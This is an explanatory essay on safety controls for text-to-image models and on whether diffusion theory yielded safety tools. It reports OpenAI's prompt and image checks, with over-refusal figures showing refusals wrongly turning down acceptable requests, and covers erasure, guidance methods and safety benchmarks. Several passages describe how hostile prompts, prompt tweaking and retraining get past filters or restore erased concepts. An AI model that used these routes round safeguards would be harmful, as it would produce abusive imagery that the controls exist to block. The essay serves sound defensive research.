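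### OpenAI's checks before and after generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers of controls. ChatGPT's language model can refuse to pass a request to the image generator. If it passes the request on, classifiers check the text and any uploaded pictures. After generation, another model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, checks the image before the user sees it.

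OpenAI measured how much the refusals add to its other controls, using thousands of hostile conversations written by outside testers. The refusals reduced the share of cases that produced forbidden content from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly turned down from 5.9% to 14.4%.

To protect living artists, OpenAI's system also refused requests for their styles, even though the model could imitate some artists. ESD instead changes the weights so that the model loses the style. A refusal leaves other styles untouched, but it works only while OpenAI controls the software around the model.

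OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the prompt check and the image check on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request and can use tools before it generates an image.

| Mode | Pictures generated | Forbidden pictures | Prompt check caught | Image check caught | At least one check caught | Missed, as a share of all pictures |
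|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% | 0.9% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% | 0.8% |

The two checks complement each other well. In standard mode, 27 of the 685 forbidden pictures got past both, compared with about 20 expected if their mistakes were independent. Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn hostile requests into safe ones. But the checks caught a smaller share of these, so the final result was almost the same in both modes.

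For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results by category. The larger model produced a safe picture for 88% of the hostile prompts about hate, but for only 10% of those about sexual content. In the sexual category, the checks blocked 89% and missed 0.5%. The model would apparently draw most of the requested sexual content if nothing blocked it. Protection against such content therefore depends heavily on code outside the weights, and users of a hosted service cannot remove that code.

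OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains that the company also filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data so that its models do not learn to produce it.

These test results do not show how often the service fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. The set of prompts was also fixed, so the results are a poor guide to how often the service fails when users keep adapting a prompt until it works. At 4 billion pictures a week, even one failure in a million would produce 4,000 forbidden pictures each week.

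One such failure became public in June 2026. Researchers at Mindgard, a British security start-up, slightly changed a popular prompt for making humorous pictures. ChatGPT responded with sexualised and graphically violent images that appeared to break OpenAI's rules, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). The prompt looked harmless, so the early checks had little to detect. The check on finished pictures should have stopped the images but did not. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

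### Google, Black Forest Labs, Stability AI and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes a latent diffusion model whose training data was filtered for safety and quality in several stages. Google built its newer Gemini image models on its general-purpose Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* and its card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* refer readers to the underlying models' cards for the architecture. Both cards give the amount of image output in tokens, the units in which language models process data, but that does not establish how the models generate images.

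Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a related model that edits video, lists "advanced production filters", an invisible watermark called SynthID, and varied synthetic captions in the training data. The filters could apply to prompts, finished output or both. A watermark helps people recognise a generated picture but does not prevent anyone from making it.

Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, publishes the weights of some of its models, so it needs controls that still work after people download them. In its 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an image editor with public weights, the company reports that it filtered sexual content out of the training data. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts", mainly to prevent sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. This is the closest any of these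 developers comes to describing concept erasure, but the company does not give the training target, so outsiders can't tell whether it used score arithmetic.

The licence for that model also requires anyone who deploys it to use filters or review the pictures by hand. Black Forest Labs filters prompts, uploads and finished pictures on its own hosted service.

Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, reports in its model card for version 3.5 that it trained the model on synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". That description does not reveal what the filter removed. The company also advises developers to run their own tests and add further protections.

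Much less is known about xAI's image controls. In January 2026, after people had used its Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs, the social network X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. X did not say whether these measures acted on the request, the model or the finished picture.

### Models with guidance built in

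Ordinary classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step. Chenlin Meng and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the second run in 2022, called guidance distillation. They trained a second network, the student, to output the guided prediction directly. Black Forest Labs used guidance distillation for FLUX.1 dev. With $w$ as the guidance scale, the student learns to output

$$G_c = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

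A single run gives only $G_c$, and nobody can work out the two original predictions from it. A developer can run the student again with a negative prompt $n$ and subtract the results, but the difference is then already amplified:

$$G_c - G_n = w\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_n)$$

In the earlier example with predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the prompt and the negative prompt differ by 0.1. At a scale of 3, a perfect student would output 1.1 and 0.8, which differ by 0.3. Applying guidance again at a scale of 3 would therefore multiply the original difference by 9. Running the student a second time for the negative prompt would also cancel the saving in computation.

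The same problem affects ESD's training target. If a developer uses the student's outputs in place of the original predictions, a nominal strength of 1 acts like a strength of $w$. A setting that did little damage on an older model could do much more on a distilled one. Real students only approximate the formula, and less accurately for inputs that were rare in their training, so developers have to find the right strength by testing.

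Value Sign Flip, which Wenqi Guo and Shan Du presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, moves the subtraction into the attention layers. The network processes the prompt and the negative prompt together, but the method reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the attention weights for the words of the two texts, and $v_i$ and $u_j$ are their values, the output at one location is

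$$\sum_i a_i v_i - \alpha\sum_j b_j u_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A location that strongly matches the unwanted words gives them larger weights $b_j$, so the subtraction is stronger there. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, values of 1 and 2, and $\alpha=1$, the output is $0.7-0.6=0.1$.

Guo and Du report that models with few sampling steps followed negative prompts significantly better with this method than with earlier ones, with competitive image quality. They also found it better than classifier-free guidance on ordinary models. They tested it on difficult pairs of prompts and negative prompts, so their results do not show how well it resists hostile prompts. The method subtracts attention values instead of scores, so its result does not correspond to a ratio of densities.

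### Models with only a few steps

Safe guidance normally makes a small correction at each of many steps. Some newer models generate a picture in only four or eight steps, which leaves fewer chances to correct it. One kind, called MeanFlow, learns the average velocity over a long interval so that a single step can cover it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which guidance moved most samples into the safe region in 20 steps, but in two steps samples could still end up in the unsafe region. Stronger corrections can compensate for having fewer steps, but they can also ruin the picture.

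Filtering the prompt's vectors does not depend on the number of steps, but it has become harder too. Older models used CLIP's text encoder, in which a single word's vector often carries most of a prompt's unsafe meaning. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also use encoders from language models, which spread that meaning over the vectors of the whole sentence.

Choi and Yoon propose VESFlow, which changes the velocity with a safety classifier. Let $\bar x$ be the model's current estimate of the clean image and $g(\bar x)$ the classifier's probability that it is unsafe. Time $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished picture. The method adds a multiple of

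$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\;\frac{\nabla g(\bar x)}{1-g(\bar x)}$$

to the velocity. This is classifier guidance towards the condition "safe". It needs no unconditional prediction, so it also works on models with built-in guidance. The division by $1-g$ strengthens the push when the picture looks risky. For the same gradient, a probability of 0.9 gives nine times the push of a probability of 0.1.

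The factor $t/(1-t)$ grows without limit at the start of sampling, so Choi and Yoon cap it. This growth comes from a shortcut in their derivation, which uses the classifier's gradient with respect to the clean estimate $\bar x$ instead of the noised image. The exact gradient contains another factor, which measures how much $\bar x$ changes when the noised image changes and is very small in heavy noise. If the data follow a Gaussian with variance 1, then at $t=0.95$ the factor $t/(1-t)$ is 19 and the missing one is about 0.055, so the correct product is about 1.05. The cap and a tuned strength therefore have to make up for the missing factor.

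Choi and Yoon tested the method on an eight-step version of FLUX and a four-step MeanFlow model. The table shows attack success rates for published hostile prompts, which nobody had adapted to the defences. The tester could choose only the text. DVE, another recent method for flow models, steers towards a substitute concept.

| Control | FLUX: Ring-A-Bell nudity | FLUX: MMA-Diffusion nudity | FLUX: violence | MeanFlow: Ring-A-Bell nudity | MeanFlow: MMA-Diffusion nudity | MeanFlow: violence |
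|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 67% | 82% | 71% | 42% | 81% |
| ESD | 60% | 37% | 35% | 67% | 29% | 48% |
| UCE | 65% | 56% | 73% | 62% | 35% | 66% |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 72% | 63% | 88% | 66% | 33% | 76% |
| DVE | 29% | 19% | 18% | 57% | 33% | 69% |
| VESFlow | 27% | 5% | 43% | 15% | 8% | 50% |

Safety-Guided Flow had worked well with SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on its own it had almost no effect here, even after Choi and Yoon retuned it for few steps. VESFlow was clearly the best against nudity but not against violence. On FLUX, DVE and ESD both stopped more violence than VESFlow, although Choi and Yoon found that DVE's strong push also changed the meaning of the rest of the picture.

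VESFlow left FID on ordinary captions almost unchanged, partly because it skips harmless prompts. Before sampling, it compares the prompt with a list of unsafe words and makes no correction if the similarity is low. Skipping the correction also saves time, since the full method takes 2.2 seconds per picture on FLUX instead of 0.9. However, a hostile prompt that falls below the similarity threshold gets no protection.

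Skipping the correction at just the first step raised the attack success rate of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts from 27% to 58% on FLUX. This supports the earlier finding that guidance works best early. The method depends on its classifier, so a nudity classifier does not stop violent images. Choi and Yoon tested only models from the FLUX family.

*SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's attention instead. FLUX has over 1,000 attention heads, small units that each relate parts of the text and image differently. The method looks for heads in which unsafe words produce vectors along a few characteristic directions. It calculates what share of a vector's squared length lies along these directions, then rotates that part of the vector by an amount that grows with the share. For example, if the first axis is the only unsafe direction, the vector $(3,4)$ has a share of $9/25=0.36$.

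The rotation keeps the vector's length and changes only part of it, which should limit damage to harmless content. Training moves the model's predictions for unsafe prompts as far as possible from its original predictions, without specifying what to draw instead. Gradient ascent has a similarly open-ended goal, but this method trains only the rotations.

### Generators that draw piece by piece

OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike its predecessor DALL·E 3, which used diffusion. xAI also described Aurora, the image generator it added to Grok in December 2024, as autoregressive. An autoregressive model represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. It doesn't use noised images, so it has no score to add or subtract.

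A developer can still combine the model's predictions, as the *Obliviate* experiments did. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and its logarithm can take the place of the score in the guidance formula. If $z_{\le i}$ stands for the tokens up to position $i$, guidance at a scale of $w$ samples the next token with probability proportional to

$$p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\;p(c\mid z_{\le i})^{w}$$

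This has the same flaw as guidance in a diffusion model, because the last factor averages the probabilities and then raises the result to a power, while the tilted distribution requires raising each probability to that power before averaging.

Some generators may combine the two designs. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) suggests that GPT-4o generates images with an autoregressive model followed by a diffusion-based decoder, though it infers this from the outputs alone. If so, part of the system has a score, but only OpenAI could apply guidance to it.

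When image generation is built into a language model, developers can also control the pictures through the same training that shapes the model's other behaviour, as the newsletter Interconnects points out. OpenAI's thinking mode shows what such training can achieve. Only 6.7% of the pictures it made from hostile prompts contained forbidden content, compared with 22% in standard mode.

### Public weights and the EU ban

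Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies or force their owners to keep a filter. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks that governments commissioned, makes this point. A licence that requires filters can influence companies that deploy the model openly, but not someone who uses it anonymously at home.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants on public model sites that were made to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of these variants, 96% depicted women, and many were intended for sexual images.

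These variants show that users commonly train models further and that others can easily reuse the results, without the training pictures or the skill to train a model. A user who retrains a model to produce an erased concept can share that version too. The study did not measure how often people restored concepts that a developer had erased, so it can't show which built-in controls failed.

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into nude pictures, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. The ban targets providers and uses, so authorities can act against a company that offers such an app whether it runs a diffusion model or an autoregressive one. The ban can't remove the capability from model weights that people have already downloaded.

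## Did diffusion theory produce safety tools alongside capability?

The case for answering yes rests on four premises:

1. Safe guidance and concept erasure derive from the theory of the score.
2. They appeared alongside the capabilities that came from the same theory.
3. They are safety tools, not just general ways of controlling a picture.
4. The theory made a difference that simpler methods would not have made.

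All four conditions have to hold, because a tool can come from a theory and still arrive too late, serve harmful purposes equally well, or work no better than a filter.

### What the papers credit

Schramowski and colleagues write that Safe Latent Diffusion uses "the same principles as classifier-free guidance". Gandikota and colleagues say that Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) draws on classifier-free guidance and on the composition of energy-based models, where "A and not B" is a difference between two log-densities. They derive its training target from Bayes' rule. Both papers' accounts therefore support the first premise.

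Theory explains only part of Safe Latent Diffusion. The subtracted term comes from guidance, but the threshold, warm-up and momentum do not follow from any probability distribution. Schramowski and colleagues recommend ranges for these settings, such as a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, based on how they affect the picture. Koulischer and colleagues call the resulting guidance scale "heuristic".

The origin of negative prompts is harder to establish. Gandikota and colleagues describe them as "an inference technique in the community", and Max Woolf's 2022 article shows that users valued them for improving pictures, not for safety. Du, Li and Mordatch had already published a formula for negating a concept in 2020, but users may have found the trick on their own, since it takes only one change to software that runs classifier-free guidance. Even if they did, the trick relies on a formula that Ho and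 Salimans had derived from Bayes' rule.

A more serious objection is that a similar idea worked in language models, which predict words and have no noised images or score. In 2021, Timo Schick and colleagues showed that these models could reduce their own toxic output by using what they had learned about toxicity. The papers on Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD both cite this work as a precedent. Diffusion theory therefore can't have been the only route to the idea.

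A defender of the first premise can reply that diffusion theory, by linking noise predictions to scores, gave researchers a reason to expect that subtracting one noise prediction from another would produce a sensible picture. The theory may not have been necessary, since an engineer might have tried the subtraction anyway, but the researchers who built these two tools started from it.

### How long the safety tools took

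The table separates general advances from safety measures.

| Date | General advance | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Composition of energy-based models, including "not" | |
| May 2021 | Classifier guidance | |
| December 2021 | Classifier-free guidance, presented at a workshop; GLIDE | Removal of people from GLIDE's training data |
| August 2022 | Public release of Stable Diffusion | Filter on finished pictures |
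| November 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Safe Latent Diffusion; removal of explicit training pictures |
| March 2023 | | ESD |
| October 2024 | | Dynamic negative guidance |

Safe guidance came 18 months after classifier guidance, and erasure came after 22. The lags are 11 and 15 months if counted from the workshop on classifier-free guidance, but only 3 and 7 months if counted from the release of Stable Diffusion, when the public first got the weights.

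Whether such a lag matters depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safe guidance at any time and apply it to every later picture. But people who downloaded Stable Diffusion in August 2022 could keep using it without Safe Latent Diffusion or ESD, so even a three-month lag was too long for that release.

GLIDE's data filter and Stable Diffusion's image filter were the safety measures that arrived on time, and neither needed score theory. This weakens the second premise, since developers were using the theory to improve pictures and relying on other methods for safety.

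The best reply is that the theory made capability and safety uses possible at about the same time, and the lag arose because researchers were slower to apply it to safety. The 2020 paper included a "not" operation a year before classifier guidance existed. Once the guidance formula was known, a safety version required only a description of the unwanted content and a change of sign. This is a weaker claim than saying the safety tools were ready when people needed them.

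### The same term with the opposite sign

Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that reversing their guidance could make a model generate mainly inappropriate content. They also warn that similar techniques could censor generative models, and they urge anyone who uses Safe Latent Diffusion to state openly what it suppresses. The ESD preprint discusses incomplete erasure and damage to other concepts, but not the use of the same technique for harm. The ethics statement of *Safety-Guided Flow*, by Kim and colleagues, mentions only protective purposes.

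Users probably gain little from reversing the sign of a published safety method, because asking an unprotected model for violent pictures already applies positive guidance towards violence. Reversal matters more for erasure, because Liu and Zhang could restore erased objects by training with positive guidance. But that requires access to the weights, and anyone who wanted the erased content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 could download the original model.

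Safety tools other than score arithmetic can also be reversed. A nudity classifier can select explicit pictures for a training set as easily as it can exclude them, so requiring safety tools to be useless for harm would rule out ordinary filters too.

Censorship is a different problem because the tool is working as designed. A provider can replace "nudity" in the safety text with the name of a political symbol, and the mathematics stays the same. Score arithmetic is therefore a tool for controlling what a model generates, and whether Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD are safety tools depends on what they are used to suppress and who decides that.

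A broader objection is that guidance strengthens the effect of harmful prompts as much as that of harmless ones. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that following the prompt can be dangerous. They study pictures that are harmful because of what they help people do, such as a fake record that supports a fraud or a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medicines. They sent 669 requests for such pictures to 11 current generators, which refused only 2.45% on average.

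Three AI models then rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt and how fully it realised the requested harm. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.38%, but also had the highest average scores for matching the prompt (4.64) and realising the harm (4.93). Wan 2.7 Image had the lowest, at 3.73 and 3.68. Across the 11 generators, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.96 (1 would mean identical rankings).

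Part of this correlation is built in because every prompt asked for something harmful, and a picture that matched such a prompt well would usually be harmful too. The study also compared whole products, which differ in much more than guidance, and some may not use diffusion. The study supports the general point that models that follow prompts more closely are more likely to produce harmful images when asked, but it doesn't measure how much guidance contributes.

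### Tools that need no score theory

The fourth premise is that theory made a difference. The obvious comparison is with data filters and image classifiers, because developers can build them without any knowledge of the score. Most of the controls that developers of widely used generators describe are also of these two kinds.

The theory-based tools compare well with data filtering. On I2P prompts, ESD reduced nudity more than Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and it used a tiny fraction of the compute. Developers can also apply ESD to problems they discover after training. But erasure often only suppresses a concept, whereas a filtered model never learns from the removed pictures.

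Another advantage of safe guidance and erasure over crude filters is that they do not refuse harmless requests. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports how often various defences returned a picture for ordinary captions. ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion always did, while GuardT2I, an openly available filter, did so for only 27% of the captions in one collection and 52% in another. The commercial filters returned a picture in 96% to 99.85% of cases, so the advantage over a good filter is small. A returned picture also may not show what the user requested.

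Classifiers also miss harmful pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested five dedicated safety detectors on 500 harmful pictures from their study and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds. The detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. The researchers then had GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, check separately whether each picture contained harmful content, whether it would help someone use that content, and whether the context was harmless. This method caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures and flagged none of the harmless ones.

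So the remedy for the weak classifiers was a better classifier, which again did not rely on score theory. Subtracting scores would be hard to apply here because a poster with a dangerous dose of medicine may look almost the same as one with the correct dose, leaving no obvious visual concept to push away from. Zhu and colleagues did not test safe guidance or erasure, but their examples suggest a limit to what such methods can express.

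### What later theory diagnosed and repaired

Theory's clearest advantage is that it explains why the early tools failed. Koulischer and colleagues call the simple sign change used in negative prompts "fundamentally flawed", even though users had found it effective. Their fix, which follows from the same analysis, scales the push away from the unwanted concept by $p/(1-p)$, the odds that the image shows that concept.

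The Safe Denoiser and *Signed Rectified Flow* lead to the same factor through different derivations. The agreement among all three derivations suggests that the theory determines the factor instead of merely justifying a preferred method. By contrast, the heuristic in Safe Latent Diffusion gives a push that weakens where it is most needed.

However, developers can only approximate these repairs on a large model, so the guarantee no longer holds. Koulischer and colleagues tested their repair mainly on small datasets.

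Timing shows how hard it is to credit theory with an improvement. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier safety guidance for relying on heuristics that do not specify when to intervene. Their method, Safety-Guided Flow, acts at the very beginning of generation, before Safe Latent Diffusion usually starts. When they added it to Safe Latent Diffusion, the success rate of fixed hostile prompts from MMA-Diffusion fell from 88% to 30%, and FID barely changed, from 36.5 to 36.8.

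Some of this gain came from new information, because Safety-Guided Flow also uses unsafe example pictures. The Safe Denoiser reached 48% with the same examples. The theorem about early guidance also has a gap, so the evidence for the timing comes from experiments. An experimenter could have found that timing by trying different windows. In 2022, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion already had no warm-up, so its guidance began at the first step.

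Theory can also help safety without producing a tool, though benchmark scores don't measure this benefit. For example, the proof that guidance doesn't sample from the tilted distribution gives providers a reason to test their models instead of relying on the guidance scale.

### Measuring safety against capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer a way to make the comparison depend less on such judgements. They define differential safety progress as technical improvement that benefits safety more than other properties, and safetywashing as presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

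Their method starts with a table $B$ of results on ordinary benchmarks, with one row for each model. After putting all benchmarks on the same scale, they find the direction $u$ along which the models differ most. Multiplying the table by this direction gives each model a single capability score. They then compare the ranking by capability with the ranking by a safety benchmark $s$:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{\text{rank}}(Bu,\,s)$$

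A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability, and one near 0 means that it measures something else, though not necessarily something useful. If the correlation is negative, more capable models tend to score as less safe. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined, mostly for language models, correlated strongly with capability.

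They also compared two measures of robustness in image classifiers. Robustness on ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of difficult photographs, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while robustness to images optimised against each classifier had a correlation of −0.42. Fixed collections of hostile prompts for image generators may also be a poor guide to robustness against optimised attacks, since an unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked much safer on them than version 1.4.

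None of the studies discussed here applied the full method to image generators, but FVH-Bench suggests what the result might be. Ren and colleagues count higher scores as safer, so the harm ratings would have to be reversed, turning the correlation of 0.96 into −0.96. That would mean this kind of safety gets worse as models get better at following prompts. To remove the built-in overlap between the two measures, researchers would need to measure capability on harmless prompts and harm on a separate set.

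Researchers have to apply different tools to the same model, and measure both safety and capability, to see what a particular tool contributes. Comparing models does not show this. Ren and colleagues warn that later work often abandons such controls, so a benchmark should be hard to improve through capability alone.

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that FID and the CLIP score miss much of the damage safety alignment does to a model's capability. The paper uses TIFA, a test with about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions about the resulting pictures, such as how many dogs there are or what colour a vase is. A model that can interpret images answers the questions, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

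The next table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The unsafe prompts come from I2P's sexual category and four sets of hostile prompts. The tester supplies only text. DES and SAGE retrain the text encoder so that unsafe prompts have the same effect as safe ones.

| Control | Unsafe prompts that succeed | FID | CLIP score | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
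| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES improves the model's FID but lowers its TIFA score by 4.7 points. On questions about food, the TIFA score falls from 84.1 to 71.1. Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text vectors, which move closer together and end up with different neighbours, so the model confuses prompts it used to distinguish. SAGE adds two terms to DES's training loss to preserve the vectors' spread and their similarities.

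SAGE has the best overall balance in the table, although its own developers ran the comparison. Its repair comes from the geometry of text vectors, not from score theory. Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses score arithmetic, provides the least protection. The comparison covers only nudity, and it leaves out ESD, dynamic negative guidance and Safety-Guided Flow, so it doesn't show how the theory's later tools would perform.

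Comparing methods at a single setting can mislead, because almost any tool becomes safer if the developer accepts more damage. Koulischer and colleagues avoided this by varying the guidance strength and comparing FID at the same share of forbidden pictures. A method with a better FID at every share has improved the trade-off between safety and damage. That would count as differential safety progress, provided the capability measure also detects losses like those found with TIFA.

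The same theory also produced capability. Classifier-free guidance became a standard part of image generators, while their largest developers do not report using safe guidance. A better FID and a lower share of harmful pictures are not measured on a common scale, so the two gains cannot be compared directly. Judged by adoption, the gain in capability has been much larger.

### What one technology can show

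Even if all four premises held for diffusion, they would show only that a theory can support both capability and safety, not how often this happens. Diffusion is also a favourable example because its safety tools are already known. To estimate the frequency fairly, one would choose a set of theoretical advances in machine learning without regard to their later uses, then record which capabilities and safety tools came from each and when.

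Diffusion models are also unusual because their outputs have an exact mathematical meaning, and adding or subtracting these outputs corresponds to an operation on probabilities. Most quantities inside a neural network have no such interpretation, so a theory that explains why a network trains well may not offer a comparable way to control what it produces.

Some of the idea carries over to autoregressive models, which draw a picture piece by piece, because developers can also apply guidance to the probabilities these models produce. But the results about noise levels, early guidance and samplers depend on gradual denoising, so they do not automatically apply to autoregressive models.
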